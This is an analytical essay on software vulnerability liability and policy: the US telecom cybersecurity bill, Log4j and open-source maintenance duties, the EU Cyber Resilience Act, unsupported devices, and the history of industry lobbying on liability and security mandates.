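A bill now before the US Senate would create a kind of safe harbour without first creating any new liability. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026) in September. It responds to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into at least nine American telecoms companies. According to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*, the hackers obtained records of who called whom and in some cases intercepted calls and texts. Biden administration officials said basic measures, including up-to-date patching, would have made the campaign far harder.

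*Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes a bill that would set up a working group of companies, experts and federal agencies inside the Commerce Department. The group would write voluntary security practices for the industry within 18 months and review them every two years. The bill would also create a network of independent assessors, who could certify that a company had adopted and maintained the practices.

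According to the privacy group EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the bill would limit the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to take enforcement action against them. The beneficiaries would likely be what the bill calls "eligible entities", which would likely have to adopt the practices and obtain certification. Eligible entities include telephone companies and any supplier for which the working group writes practices. A network software vendor could therefore qualify, as Cisco might for the BroadWorks calling service.

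If certification brings protection, the bill would create a safe harbour based on the vendor's process, with no minimum standard for the product itself. A certified vendor could sell a telephone company a billing program with an SQL injection flaw and still have a defence. The working group could, however, list defects that no certified product may have, which would bring the bill closer to Dempsey's proposal.

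The companies that would benefit would help write those practices. Industry members would choose one of the group's two chairs, and a Commerce Department official would be the other. The bill bars members from votes that would "directly and materially benefit" them or their employers. Read strictly, this rule would keep a telephone company's representative from voting on any practice that could protect the company from lawsuits. The group could hardly function under that reading, so it would probably adopt a looser one.

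Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, calls the bill "a dangerous proposal" that could make a bad problem much worse. He argues that AI systems are driving an alarming rise in newly discovered vulnerabilities, so this is the wrong time to relax the pressure on companies. His point about the states is especially strong because federal regulators have stepped back. In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission scrapped rules, adopted after Salt Typhoon, that would have required telephone companies to secure their networks and certify each year that they had a plan to do so. If Congress also restricts the states, few enforcers will be left to act against companies that neglect their security.

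The sponsors argue that voluntary practices can keep up with attackers better than fixed rules. Cruz contrasts the bill with "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated", and had earlier criticised "outdated checklists and top-down regulations" in a Senate Commerce Committee statement, *Chairman Cruz*. Warner says networks will be more resilient if companies adopt best practices. In their summary of the bill, the sponsors add that the industry lacks a common set of practices designed for telecoms.

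None of this explains why companies should also get protection from lawsuits, and neither senator mentions liability in the remarks that Starks and The Record quote. The usual argument is that companies need a reward for adopting voluntary practices, and that certification costs money. That argument is weaker where companies already face little liability. A telephone company's business customers have usually signed contracts that limit what they can claim, so a safe harbour could mainly hurt people outside those contracts and state officials acting for them.

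Warner was more sceptical of voluntary measures a year ago. When the federal rules were scrapped, he objected in a statement to replacing an enforceable approach with "undefined 'flexible' solutions" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2025). His bill would at least define the solutions, though companies could still ignore them. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first, but its sponsors could reintroduce it.

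## Who can be required to fix open-source and abandoned software?

Lawmakers can require a company that sells a product to fix the open-source code inside it, as the EU has done. Requiring the same of the volunteers who wrote the code would achieve little, since they earn nothing from it and can stop working on it. Abandoned products are even harder to get fixed, because the vendor may have closed or may no longer employ anyone who understands the product.

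### How a flaw in Log4j reached thousands of products

Log4j's records can include text that users type into a program, such as a name in a login box. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, traces the flaw to July 2013, when someone requested a feature that would let Log4j look up data stored elsewhere and supplied the code. The volunteers reviewed and accepted it.

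The feature unintentionally let attackers run their own code without a password. If an attacker typed a specially written line into a login box, Log4j could treat it as an instruction to contact the attacker's server and run whatever code it found there.

By 2021, programmers had built Log4j into thousands of other software packages, many of which went into larger products. A utility might buy a network management program that included a reporting tool bought from another developer, and that tool might contain Log4j. The utility would probably not know that Log4j was there, and the program's maker might not either. Apache could not warn them directly, because it does not track who uses its code.

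An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. The volunteers wrote the patch in public, as open-source projects often do, where attackers could have seen it. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a partly obscured picture of an exploit on social media. Apache released the patch the next day, earlier than it had planned and 16 days after the first report. Researchers soon found more flaws, and the volunteers issued three more releases by 28 December.

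The maintainers therefore did roughly what a duty to supply would have required. Much of the delay came later, because many operators had to wait for each vendor to find Log4j in its products and release a patch. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about a year's work for 16 people. Lists of the components in each product should have shortened the search, but none of the groups the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about these lists reported using them to find Log4j.

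By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though it warned that few victims had to report attacks. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

### Who could bear the duty?

Maintainers know the code best, but they are the worst candidates for a legal duty to fix it. They usually offer it "as is", earn nothing from it to pay for repairs or fines, and could avoid the duty by ceasing to publish. Funding would probably have done more than a legal threat to prevent the Log4j flaw. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a security expert who looked closely at the feature behind the flaw, added in 2013, could have spotted the danger, but the volunteers had no such expert.

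The company that builds the component into a product is a better candidate. It chose the component, earns money from the product and can usually reach its customers. It can also switch off a risky feature or replace the component. The drawback is that thousands of companies may have to investigate the same flaw, and some will understand little of the component's code.

A foundation such as Apache can receive reports, set procedures and pay for security reviews. But it does not employ the volunteers, so it cannot order them to work through the Christmas holidays. If it faced large fines, it might drop the projects that most needed its help.

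The state can pay for maintenance. The board recommended more public and private investment in open-source security, and a trial of maintenance support for code that critical services depend on. Germany launched the Sovereign Tech Fund for a similar purpose in 2022, and the fund has since paid for work on Log4j. Public money suits widely used code because no single company has much reason to pay for a repair that also benefits its competitors. However, a grant does not entitle a utility to a patch, and officials have to guess which obscure component will cause the next emergency.

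### The Cyber Resilience Act's answer

The Cyber Resilience Act requires the company that sells the finished product to supply fixes and to take care when choosing components. The European Union suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases or running extra tests.

Databases can be slow to record a flaw. Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025), in *Tracing Vulnerability Propagation Across Open Source Software Ecosystems*, followed 84,520 flaws across 28 open-source "ecosystems", such as versions of Linux and collections of Python code. When a flaw appeared in more than one, the median time between the first record and the last was about two years. A vendor that relied on one of the slower databases could miss a flaw that was already public elsewhere, although a late record does not prove that the software itself was patched late.

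Open-source groups won large changes to the act before it passed. The European Commission's 2022 draft already excluded non-commercial open-source code, but it treated charging for technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity. A volunteer project that charged a utility for help, just to cover its costs, might have taken on all the duties of a manufacturer. Developers also worried about who would be responsible for code in public repositories. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation and about a dozen other organisations warned in an open letter that the draft would have a "chilling effect" on open-source development.

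The final act met most of these objections:

- A project can charge for support to recover its costs, or accept donations without seeking a profit, and remain non-commercial.
- Companies can fund a project or contribute code to it without making it commercial.
- Hosting code in a public repository does not by itself count as supplying a product.
- People who contribute code to somebody else's open-source project have no duties under the act.

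The act also created a new legal category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and help to keep it viable. Apache would probably qualify. A steward's main duty, set out in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, is to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, effective handling of flaws and voluntary reporting. Stewards must also cooperate with regulators and, to the extent that they take part in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting. They do not have to write patches, and regulators cannot fine them.

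If another flaw like Log4j's appeared in 2028, the act would change little for Apache, which already had clear procedures in 2021. It would matter more to vendors that had used the code in products the act covers. A utility that had downloaded the free code directly would have no right to a patch. Operators often install open-source software this way, including PHP, which had flaws that attackers were exploiting in October 2026.

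The act offers such operators some indirect help. The Commission can set up voluntary programmes to certify the security of open-source code, and users, vendors or governments could pay for the checks. Regulators can also ask vendors for their component lists to work out which code Europe depends on most. A public fund could use the results to decide which projects to support.

### What long-term patching involves

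An operator can buy a contractual right to patches for open-source software. Red Hat, for example, sells supported versions of open-source programs and supports its main operating system for ten years or more. Volunteers often fix only recent versions of their code, so Red Hat's engineers have to adapt many patches to the older versions that customers still run, a practice called backporting.

Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari (2025), in *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components*, used Red Hat's records from 1999 to 2024 to measure how many products and components it had to patch. In the median year between 2016 and 2024, Red Hat fixed flaws in 542 products and 5,731 components. For 2024, the figures were 466 products and 5,847 components. When the researchers collected the data in August 2025, Red Hat was still investigating another 58 products and 299 components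 for flaws from 2024.

The number of Red Hat products that needed patches levelled off from about 2016, but the number of components kept rising. These figures count a component with ten flaws in a year only once, so they don't measure the number of individual patches. They also don't account for the size of Red Hat's portfolio, so the rise may reflect growth in the amount of software rather than a decline in its quality. Ruohonen and colleagues suggest that Red Hat could reduce the burden by offering fewer products.

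The study shows that a company can take responsibility for thousands of components it mostly did not write, if customers pay for the service. It does not report what this work costs or how quickly Red Hat does it. A ten-person maker of sewage pump software could not maintain that many components alone, but it could build its product on a supported operating system and pass the cost on to its customers. It would still have to patch any components the distributor did not cover.

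### Products that nobody supports

CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) warns that state-backed hackers use unsupported devices to get into newer systems that still receive patches. An old router can therefore endanger a utility that keeps everything else up to date. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, counts unsupported systems among the risks growing as AI finds more flaws, according to a summary of her article shared in Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026).

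The proposed remedies differ in who pays and in whether they still work after the vendor has closed:

| Remedy | Who pays | Helps with products already installed? | Works if the vendor has closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum support period | The vendor, then its customers through higher prices | Usually not | No |
| Paid extended support | The operator | Yes, if somebody offers it | Only if another company can write the patches |
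| Source code escrow | The operator | Only if the contract provided for it | Yes |
| Public release of source code | Whoever chooses to maintain it | Yes | Only if the code's owner releases it |
| Compulsory replacement | The operator, unless the state helps | Yes | Yes |

Minimum support periods, such as the Cyber Resilience Act's usual five years, spread the cost of patches over everyone who buys the product. Their main weakness is that equipment in a waterworks may run for decades after support ends.

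**Paid extended support** provides patches for a fee after ordinary support ends. When Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025, it offered businesses up to three more years at $61 per computer for the first year, and the price doubles each year. A utility with 1,000 such computers would pay $427,000 over the three years. The rising price encourages customers to upgrade, but a hospital cannot upgrade the computer that runs a scanner if the scanner works only with the old system.

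Buyers can also let paid support lapse. In 2014 the British government paid Microsoft about £5.5 million for a year of Windows XP patches for the public sector, including the NHS. It did not renew the deal in 2015, two years before WannaCry. Paid support also gives vendors a reason to end free support early, since they can then charge for the same patches.

Under **source code escrow**, a vendor deposits its code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The fee is usually small compared with the cost of hiring programmers to understand and maintain the code. Few utilities could afford to do that alone, though several with the same product could share the work.

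The main weakness of escrow is that source code is often not enough. The deposit may be out of date or lack the tools that turn the code into a working program. Many devices accept only updates digitally signed by the vendor, so the customer would also need the vendor's signing key. An escrow contract should cover current code, the build tools and the signing key, and the customer should test the deposit while the vendor is still in business.

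**Public release** avoids the escrow fee and lets any programmer write a patch. But it also lets attackers study the code, and nobody has to maintain it, so the product may become another unmaintained open-source project. The vendor could instead give the code to one company to maintain and require that company to keep it secret, as the European Union notes. The company would need enough paying customers to make the work worthwhile.

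**Compulsory replacement** is the most reliable remedy and often the most expensive. CISA has imposed it on US federal civilian agencies for edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, which connect a network to the outside world. In September 2025, during an active hacking campaign, CISA issued an emergency order, ED 25-03, that required agencies to disconnect unsupported Cisco firewalls. It issued a general order, Binding Operational Directive 26-02, in February 2026.

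The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* sets out the deadlines for federal agencies to deal with unsupported edge devices. Agencies had to update devices immediately if a supported version existed, and had three months to report any devices they owned that were on CISA's list of unsupported models. They must remove the listed devices by February 2027 and all other unsupported edge devices by August 2027. By February 2028, they must also have a process for finding and removing devices before support ends. The agencies bear most of the cost, and some will have to replace entire systems.

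CISA may struggle to enforce these deadlines. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed a June 2025 deadline to adopt all the settings required by an earlier directive, and 78 still had not done so in February 2026. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply fully and on time. Replacing old routers generally costs more than changing settings, so agencies may be even slower to do it.

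The directive also exempts operational technology, the systems that control machinery. An agency that runs a dam must replace an unsupported office router but may keep an equally old controller on the dam's gates. The exemption means engineers don't have to shut down equipment to meet a deadline, but it also means the directive doesn't cover the products that operators tend to keep longest.

Extending compulsory replacement to private and local utilities would require a law or a regulator's order, and probably public money. The US government's roughly $5 billion programme to replace Chinese-made equipment in telecoms networks gives some idea of the amount. Without public money, a small town would have to pay for new controllers through higher water bills, and might keep the old ones running for as long as the regulator allowed.

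## How has industry lobbied on liability and security mandates?

Software vendors have mostly lobbied against laws that would make them pay for flaws, and around 1999 they backed two laws that would have strengthened their protection from lawsuits. Operators have fought rules prescribing how they secure their own systems, but some have supported patching duties for their suppliers. Both groups want legal protection when they share information about attacks. Lobbying has helped stop or soften several proposals, though other factors usually contributed, and some mandates passed despite it.

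Two American groups appear in most of these episodes. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents large vendors, including Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco. The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every kind, so its members include vendors, utilities and the customers of both.

### UCITA

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) was a model law on software licences that each American state could adopt or ignore. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws produced it, and had also helped write the sales law that courts already applied to packaged software. According to ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, the conference's executive committee overruled one of its drafting committees in 1995 and adopted BSA's proposal for a separate set of rules on software. Vendors had therefore influenced the project years before any legislature voted on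 it.

In a filing to the Federal Trade Commission, BSA (2000) argued that rules written for goods did not suit software, and that differences between states left vendors and customers unsure of their rights. UCITA would confirm that a customer could accept a licence by clicking a button. It would also let customers return a product free of charge if they disliked a licence they had not seen before buying.

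BSA told the commission that it knew of no pattern of complaints about licences. Programs with millions of lines of code might contain "glitches", it wrote, but the industry's practice was to supply a patch, replace the product or refund the price. This practice amounted to a voluntary duty to supply, but it offered no compensation for losses larger than the price, such as the building contractor's in *Mortenson*.

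The opponents included librarians, the attorneys general of 26 states and some software developers, according to College & Research Libraries News. According to a critical article in The Harvard Crimson, a vendor could take a customer's money before revealing that the product came "as is", and could then charge for advice on flaws it had known about. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that had co-sponsored the project, withdrew.

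Computerworld reported that the Business Software Alliance lobbied the legislatures of Virginia and Maryland. Both states adopted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) in 2000, but no other state did. A few states passed laws to shield their residents from it, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which had drafted it, stopped promoting it in 2003. The defeat did vendors little harm because courts were enforcing most licence terms anyway.

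### The Y2K Act

Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Businesses expected many lawsuits when these programs failed, and asked Congress to limit such suits.

On 12 May 1999 the Year 2000 Coalition wrote to senators in support of a bill sponsored by John McCain. In the letters, printed in the Congressional Record (1999), the coalition asked for "Y2K remediation instead of litigation" and warned of frivolous suits. McCain described the signers as some 130 high-tech companies, but the printed list has about 110 names, nearly all of them trade associations. It includes makers of toys and gypsum as well as the Business Software Alliance (BSA) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

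Operators' trade associations also signed, including the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned power companies, and groups representing gas suppliers and banks. A power company might have wanted to sue the maker of a faulty control system, but its customers might also have sued it over a blackout. The power companies' support for the bill suggests that they worried more about being sued.

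The Chamber led the lobbying, with a coalition that had 200 members according to IndustryWeek's *Senate OKs Y2K Bill; Clinton Faces Dilemma*. Trial lawyers, who stood to lose fees, joined consumer groups in lobbying against the Y2K bill. President Clinton threatened to veto it. According to Time's *Y2K Problem?*, he said the bill would weaken people's right to sue and might make companies less careful with their computers.

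During the debate, Senator Barbara Boxer proposed something close to a duty to supply patches. Her amendment would have required manufacturers to repair faulty computers where possible, free for machines bought since the start of 1995 and at cost for older ones. The Senate rejected it by 66 votes to 32 on 10 June. Public Citizen's *Senators Reject Key Consumer Provisions on Y2K Bill* (1999) attributes the defeat to a "full-court press" by the Chamber and the technology industry, though the group was itself campaigning against the bill.

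Congress and the White House then agreed on a compromise. The Senate approved it 81 to 18 on 1 July, as the vote database Voteview records, and Clinton signed it. The act required courts to strictly enforce contract limits on a vendor's liability, according to FindLaw's *New Federal Law Limiting Y2K Liability*, and applied to failures before 2003. It gave vendors time to fix a problem before a customer could sue, and did not cover personal injury claims. Few serious failures occurred, so the act mattered less than either side had expected.

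### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

The best-documented fight was over a 2012 proposal by Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins to require operators of the country's most critical systems to meet security standards. The proposal covered systems whose failure could cause mass casualties or economic catastrophe. Companies and officials would have written the standards together.

Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, testified for the Chamber against the bill on 16 February. Ridge (2012), in *Securing America's Future*, predicted that flexible standards would become rigid in practice and that businesses would shift their attention from security to compliance. He also argued that if companies all had similar defences, an attacker who breached one company could breach the others. The Chamber opposed outside audits and any duty to report serious incidents to the government. It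 wanted a narrower law to help companies and the government share information about threats.

In July the sponsors made the standards voluntary and offered partial protection from lawsuits to companies that adopted them. The Chamber still opposed the bill. In a letter published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*, the sponsors told the Chamber they were "baffled", because a 2011 paper it had co-written recommended such incentives for voluntary security measures. The Chamber answered that a voluntary programme would not stay voluntary. Its chief lobbyist, Bruce Josten, predicted a "government-managed process" that would place new obligations on participating companies.

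On 2 August, the sponsors got 52 Senate votes to 46, short of the 60 they needed to end debate. They tried again on 14 November and got 51 votes to 47. Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012) reprints the letter that Josten sent senators that day. He objected that a council of federal agencies would have too much power over how businesses protected themselves, that the bill could force companies to disclose attacks publicly, and that nobody had estimated its cost. He also wanted full protection from liability, but the bill offered only partial protection. The Chamber warned that it might count the vote in its annual scorecard of how senators treat business.

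Senator Dianne Feinstein told colleagues that she had asked the Chamber for better wording on legal immunity and received none. This suggests that the Chamber preferred no bill to an improved one, although the sponsors had their own reasons for describing the exchange that way.

The technology sector mostly favoured the bill, while many bricks-and-mortar companies opposed it, according to Congressional Digest. In Dark Reading's *Chamber of Commerce puts weight behind defeat of cybersecurity bill*, the head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, regrets the bill's defeat, and an executive at the security company Trend Micro compares cyber standards to fire codes. Vendors had less to fear because the standards were meant for companies that ran critical systems, and some vendors could expect to sell more security products.

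In September Senator Jay Rockefeller, another sponsor, tried to bypass the lobbyists by writing to the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies. He blamed the August defeat largely on "a handful of business lobbying groups and trade associations", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sen. Jay Rockefeller pitches cybersecurity bill to top CEOs* (2012). About 300 companies replied. His staff reported in January 2013 that many liked the idea of a voluntary programme, though some worried that it would become compulsory or inflexible.

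It is hard to say how far the Chamber caused the defeat. In *What Happened to the Cybersecurity Bill?* (2012), Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former homeland security official, agrees with Democrats that the Chamber wanted the bill to fail and accepted concessions without offering anything in return. But he assigns as much blame to others. In his account, privacy groups had made information sharing controversial, which ruled out a smaller compromise. McCain led the opposition and then could not or would not deliver a deal. The White House had soured the mood by threatening to veto a House bill on what Baker considers flimsy grounds.

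Senators gave other reasons for opposing the bill. Charles Grassley did not trust the Department of Homeland Security with the job, because it had spent nearly $500 million on a chemical safety programme and after five years had only begun to approve plans for more than 4,000 sites. Several Republicans complained that they could not offer amendments. Five Democrats also voted no in November, among them Ron Wyden, a frequent critic of government surveillance. The sponsors were nine votes short that day, and it is unclear whether the Chamber's support would have won them those votes.

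President Obama responded with an executive order in February 2013, which led to a voluntary security framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Businesses did not get the protection from lawsuits that the bill had offered, because only Congress could grant it. That July, the Chamber backed a bill supporting voluntary standards, which became law in 2014. In his *Letter supporting S. 1353, the “Cybersecurity Act of 2013”*, Josten praised the bill's "very sensible and nonregulatory provisions".

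### Protection for sharing threat data

A power company that finds malicious software on its network might want to send a copy to the government and to other power companies. Its lawyers could worry about privacy claims if the file contains customers' personal data, antitrust law if a recipient is a competitor, and a regulator using the report against the company.

Ridge had asked Congress in 2012 to address these worries by keeping shared data out of public records, stopping regulators from using it and protecting companies that shared it in good faith. Benton's *Chamber backs Senate cyber bill* reports that the Chamber pressed the Senate in 2014 to pass such a bill "expeditiously". Congress passed a later version, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, in December 2015. Privacy groups opposed the act, which gave the Chamber much of what it had wanted in 2012.

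The act protects a company that shares threat data under its rules, but not a vendor whose flawed product let the attackers in. The power company could report the attack under the act and still sue its supplier, if their contract allowed it.

The 2015 act was due to last ten years. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it temporarily, most recently until 11 December 2026. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that three dozen business groups, including associations of infrastructure operators, asked Congress in early November to renew it for another decade. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks and utilities want the protection to run through 2035 and hope to attach the extension to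 the annual defence bill.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has had wider business support than most cyber laws, yet its supporters have failed for more than a year to win a long renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, held up a quick renewal in 2025 because he wanted limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's work on online speech. Since business groups have struggled to get Congress to pass even a law that almost all of them favour, the difficulty of getting any bill through Congress, as well as their lobbying, may be a large part of why a law they oppose fails.

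### Software ingredient lists

A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components, of the kind that should have shortened the search for Log4j.

In 2022 the House of Representatives passed a version of the annual defence bill that would have required suppliers to the Department of Homeland Security to list the components in their software, and either certify that these had no known vulnerabilities or explain how they would deal with them. Technology trade groups asked Congress to remove the requirement, arguing that the lists were not yet standardised and that agencies were not ready to use them. The final law omitted it.

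According to vtrandy in *Cybersecurity's Original Sin (Standalone)*, BSA and three other associations wrote to congressional committee leaders again in September 2023, calling a similar requirement premature. The writer campaigns for vendor liability, so this account is hostile. Congress again imposed no general requirement.

In its agenda for 2024, BSA accepted that lists of software components could speed up incident response "once customers are prepared to use them". Some evidence supported that caution, since such lists had been of little use in the search for Log4j. But customers have little reason to prepare for lists that vendors don't supply, so waiting for customers could indefinitely postpone a requirement to supply them.

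Congress dropped the homeland security requirement in December 2022, but that same month it made component lists compulsory for new internet-capable medical devices. In 2024 the US Army decided to require the lists in most new software contracts without waiting for Congress.

### The 2023 liability proposal

In March 2023, the Biden administration proposed shifting liability to software vendors. vtrandy recounts that BSA's senior director of policy argued the change would distract companies from "higher-value activities". No bill followed, but officials had also failed to settle the standard of care.

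vtrandy sees the outcome as proof of industry's power, and describes liability as the one glaring exception among the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's recommendations, almost all of which the government carried out. That overstates the contrast, because the government also left about 15 others unadopted. Some of those presumably failed without a fight from software companies.

### Water companies, pipelines and hospitals

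Operators won their clearest victory in court. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during sanitary surveys, the regular inspections of public water systems. If an inspector found a serious weakness in the computers that ran a waterworks, the inspector would have had to make the utility fix it.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued the EPA in April. The American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association, trade associations whose members include many small utilities, joined them. The challengers argued that the EPA had presented a new rule as an interpretation of an old one, which let it skip the public consultation the law requires. The associations added that sanitary inspectors were not trained to assess computer networks and that small utilities could not afford the work. In July a federal appeals court suspended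 the rule while it considered the case, and in October the EPA withdrew it.

The court never reached a final decision, so the case did not settle whether the EPA has the power to regulate water companies' cybersecurity. Even so, the EPA gave the litigation as its reason for withdrawing. A rule made after full consultation would have taken longer but would have been harder to challenge on these grounds.

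The American Water Works Association supports some mandates. It backs a bill to create an industry-led body that would write cybersecurity rules for water systems under EPA oversight, much as NERC does for the electricity industry. Such a body would know more about pumps and small-town budgets than the EPA does, but the utilities it regulated would have a large say in how strict the rules were.

Pipeline companies softened a federal security mandate but did not defeat it. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered operators to adopt specific security measures by specific dates. Operators complained that some of the measures did not suit industrial equipment and could disrupt supplies. In July 2022 the agency replaced the order with one that lets each company propose its own measures and timetable. Security remained mandatory because the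 attack had made a voluntary approach hard to defend.

Hospitals are the clearest example of how operators' interests differ from vendors'. In 2022, the American Hospital Association supported the PATCH Act, which would have required medical device makers to supply patches. When the government proposed enforceable security requirements for hospitals in December 2023, the association objected that these would treat hospitals as if they were at fault for crimes committed against them. Each position is reasonable for an organisation that depends on other companies' patches, but together they would leave others responsible for most of the cost.

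Most associations find it harder to take such a clear position. The Chamber represents both hospitals and device makers, so a duty to supply would help some of its members and hurt others. Its members can more easily agree on limiting lawsuits and opposing federal mandates, which may be why it campaigns on them so often.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022. On 6 November 2023, as negotiations neared their end, the trade association DigitalEurope and the heads of companies including Siemens, Ericsson and Schneider Electric warned that the act could disrupt supply chains as badly as the pandemic had. They said Europe had too few independent experts to check all the products on the draft's high-risk list. They wanted a much shorter list and more freedom for vendors to assess their own products. Siemens and Schneider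 make industrial control systems, which were on the list.

Negotiators reached a deal on 30 November. They shortened the list, removing industrial control systems, and gave vendors three years to prepare for the main duties instead of the two the Commission had proposed. National governments had already pressed for a simpler classification in July, so the companies' letter was probably not decisive by itself.

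The act became stricter on patches. The Commission's draft would have required support for five years or the product's expected lifetime, whichever was shorter. The final act usually requires at least five years.

Lawmakers also kept the duty to report exploited flaws. In October 2023 dozens of security experts, some from technology companies, warned in an open letter that governments could misuse reports of unpatched flaws or let them leak. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but allowed national teams to delay passing on a report in exceptional cases. Open-source groups, which ran a separate campaign, won larger changes.

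### Britain

According to Martin, BSA has lobbied against vendor liability in Britain, arguing that it would stifle innovation. Vendors have so far avoided such liability. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, places duties on infrastructure operators and their suppliers but none on software developers as such. In its assessment of the bill, the government concedes that customers struggle to judge how secure a product is.

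Opposition to the industry's position has come partly from inside the state. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, has argued since 2024 that the market does not reward secure products. In 2025 he wrote that companies know how to build them but lack enough commercial reason to do so. Ministers rely on his agency's advice about attacks. The government's promise in October 2026 to consult on liability suggests that ministers now give some weight to his argument, and to the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack, against the industry's case.

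Martin expects vendors to resist and sees a risk of friction with the United States, where successive governments have been suspicious of foreign rules that hurt American technology companies. Vendors could therefore lobby through the US government as well as in London.

### What BSA asked for in 2026

BSA (2026) published its latest global cyber agenda on 6 October. BSA's *Cybersecurity for the Connected Age* asks governments to support "the development and deployment of patches, including for open-source software". It also asks them to invest in collecting and publishing information about vulnerabilities, and to encourage virtual patches. A virtual patch is a rule in a firewall or similar tool that blocks an attack without changing the flawed program.

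BSA's listed recommendations include no duty on vendors to supply patches. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers, who would help pay for patches, and on operators, who would install virtual patches. BSA also wants governments to replace old systems that nobody supports or can patch. Replacing them would remove a real danger, and BSA's members would sell many of the replacements.

Some of the agenda would help operators. BSA proposes that organisations track how long they take to fix vulnerabilities, and that governments use such metrics to judge whether security rules work. It also wants governments to align overlapping rules, especially on reporting incidents. A telephone company that has to report one attack to several regulators would benefit as much as a vendor would.

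BSA is asking for similar things outside the United States and Europe. In the post *AI, Sovereignty, and Security*, Krishnamoorthy and Young (2026) urge the Indian government to support patching and to buy the best available technology instead of following "misplaced local content requirements". Buying this way would protect foreign vendors' sales, whether or not it improved security.

In a 10 July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee about AI laws, BSA (2026) argues that each company's responsibilities should fit its role, so that no company has to control what is outside its power. BSA also asks Congress to override state AI laws and to keep any incident reporting narrow. The letter is not about patches, but applying the first principle to infrastructure software would support both a vendor's duty to supply patches and an operator's duty to install them.

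### How much did lobbying change?

| Proposal | What industry wanted | Result | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCITA | Vendors wanted it | Two states adopted it | State attorneys general and consumer groups opposed it |
| Y2K Act, 1999 | Vendors and many operators wanted it | Passed after a compromise | A fixed deadline, and both parties' wish to please technology companies |
| Cybersecurity Act, 2012 | The Chamber opposed it; technology groups mostly did not | Failed twice | Privacy worries, disputes over amendments, distrust of the department in charge |
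| Ingredient lists, 2022 | Vendors opposed them | Dropped for homeland security suppliers, required for medical devices | Few agencies could use them |
| Vendor liability, 2023 | Vendors opposed it | No bill | No agreed standard of care, then a new president |
| EPA water rule, 2023 | Water associations opposed it | Withdrawn | States sued, and the EPA had skipped consultation |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendors wanted fewer outside checks | Passed with fewer checks but longer support | Governments also wanted a simpler system |

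The failed American bills are weak evidence of industry influence, because most bills fail and 41 senators can usually block one. Changes to a bill's text are better evidence when they match what a lobby requested and a lawmaker admits the reason. Lieberman told the Senate in 2012 that he had made the standards voluntary because business and Republicans objected. By that measure, the Chamber had changed the bill substantially before it helped to defeat it.

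An attack can quickly change a mandate's chances of passing. The Chamber opposed compulsory incident reporting in 2012, but Congress passed a law requiring it for critical infrastructure in 2022, after the Colonial Pipeline attack. vtrandy argues that the opportunity to legislate after an attack lasts only months, so supporters of liability need a finished bill ready before the next disaster. Vendors also need a proposal ready if they want to offer a milder alternative.

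### What disclosure records leave out

Spending totals suggest that the industry is powerful, but they are of little use for understanding its lobbying on any one bill. vtrandy cites data from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, showing that the communications and electronics sector spent $585.7 million on federal lobbying in 2024. The defence sector spent about $191 million. The communications and electronics total covers lobbying on everything from tax to copyright, and it combines software vendors with telephone companies, which are operators and may want different laws.

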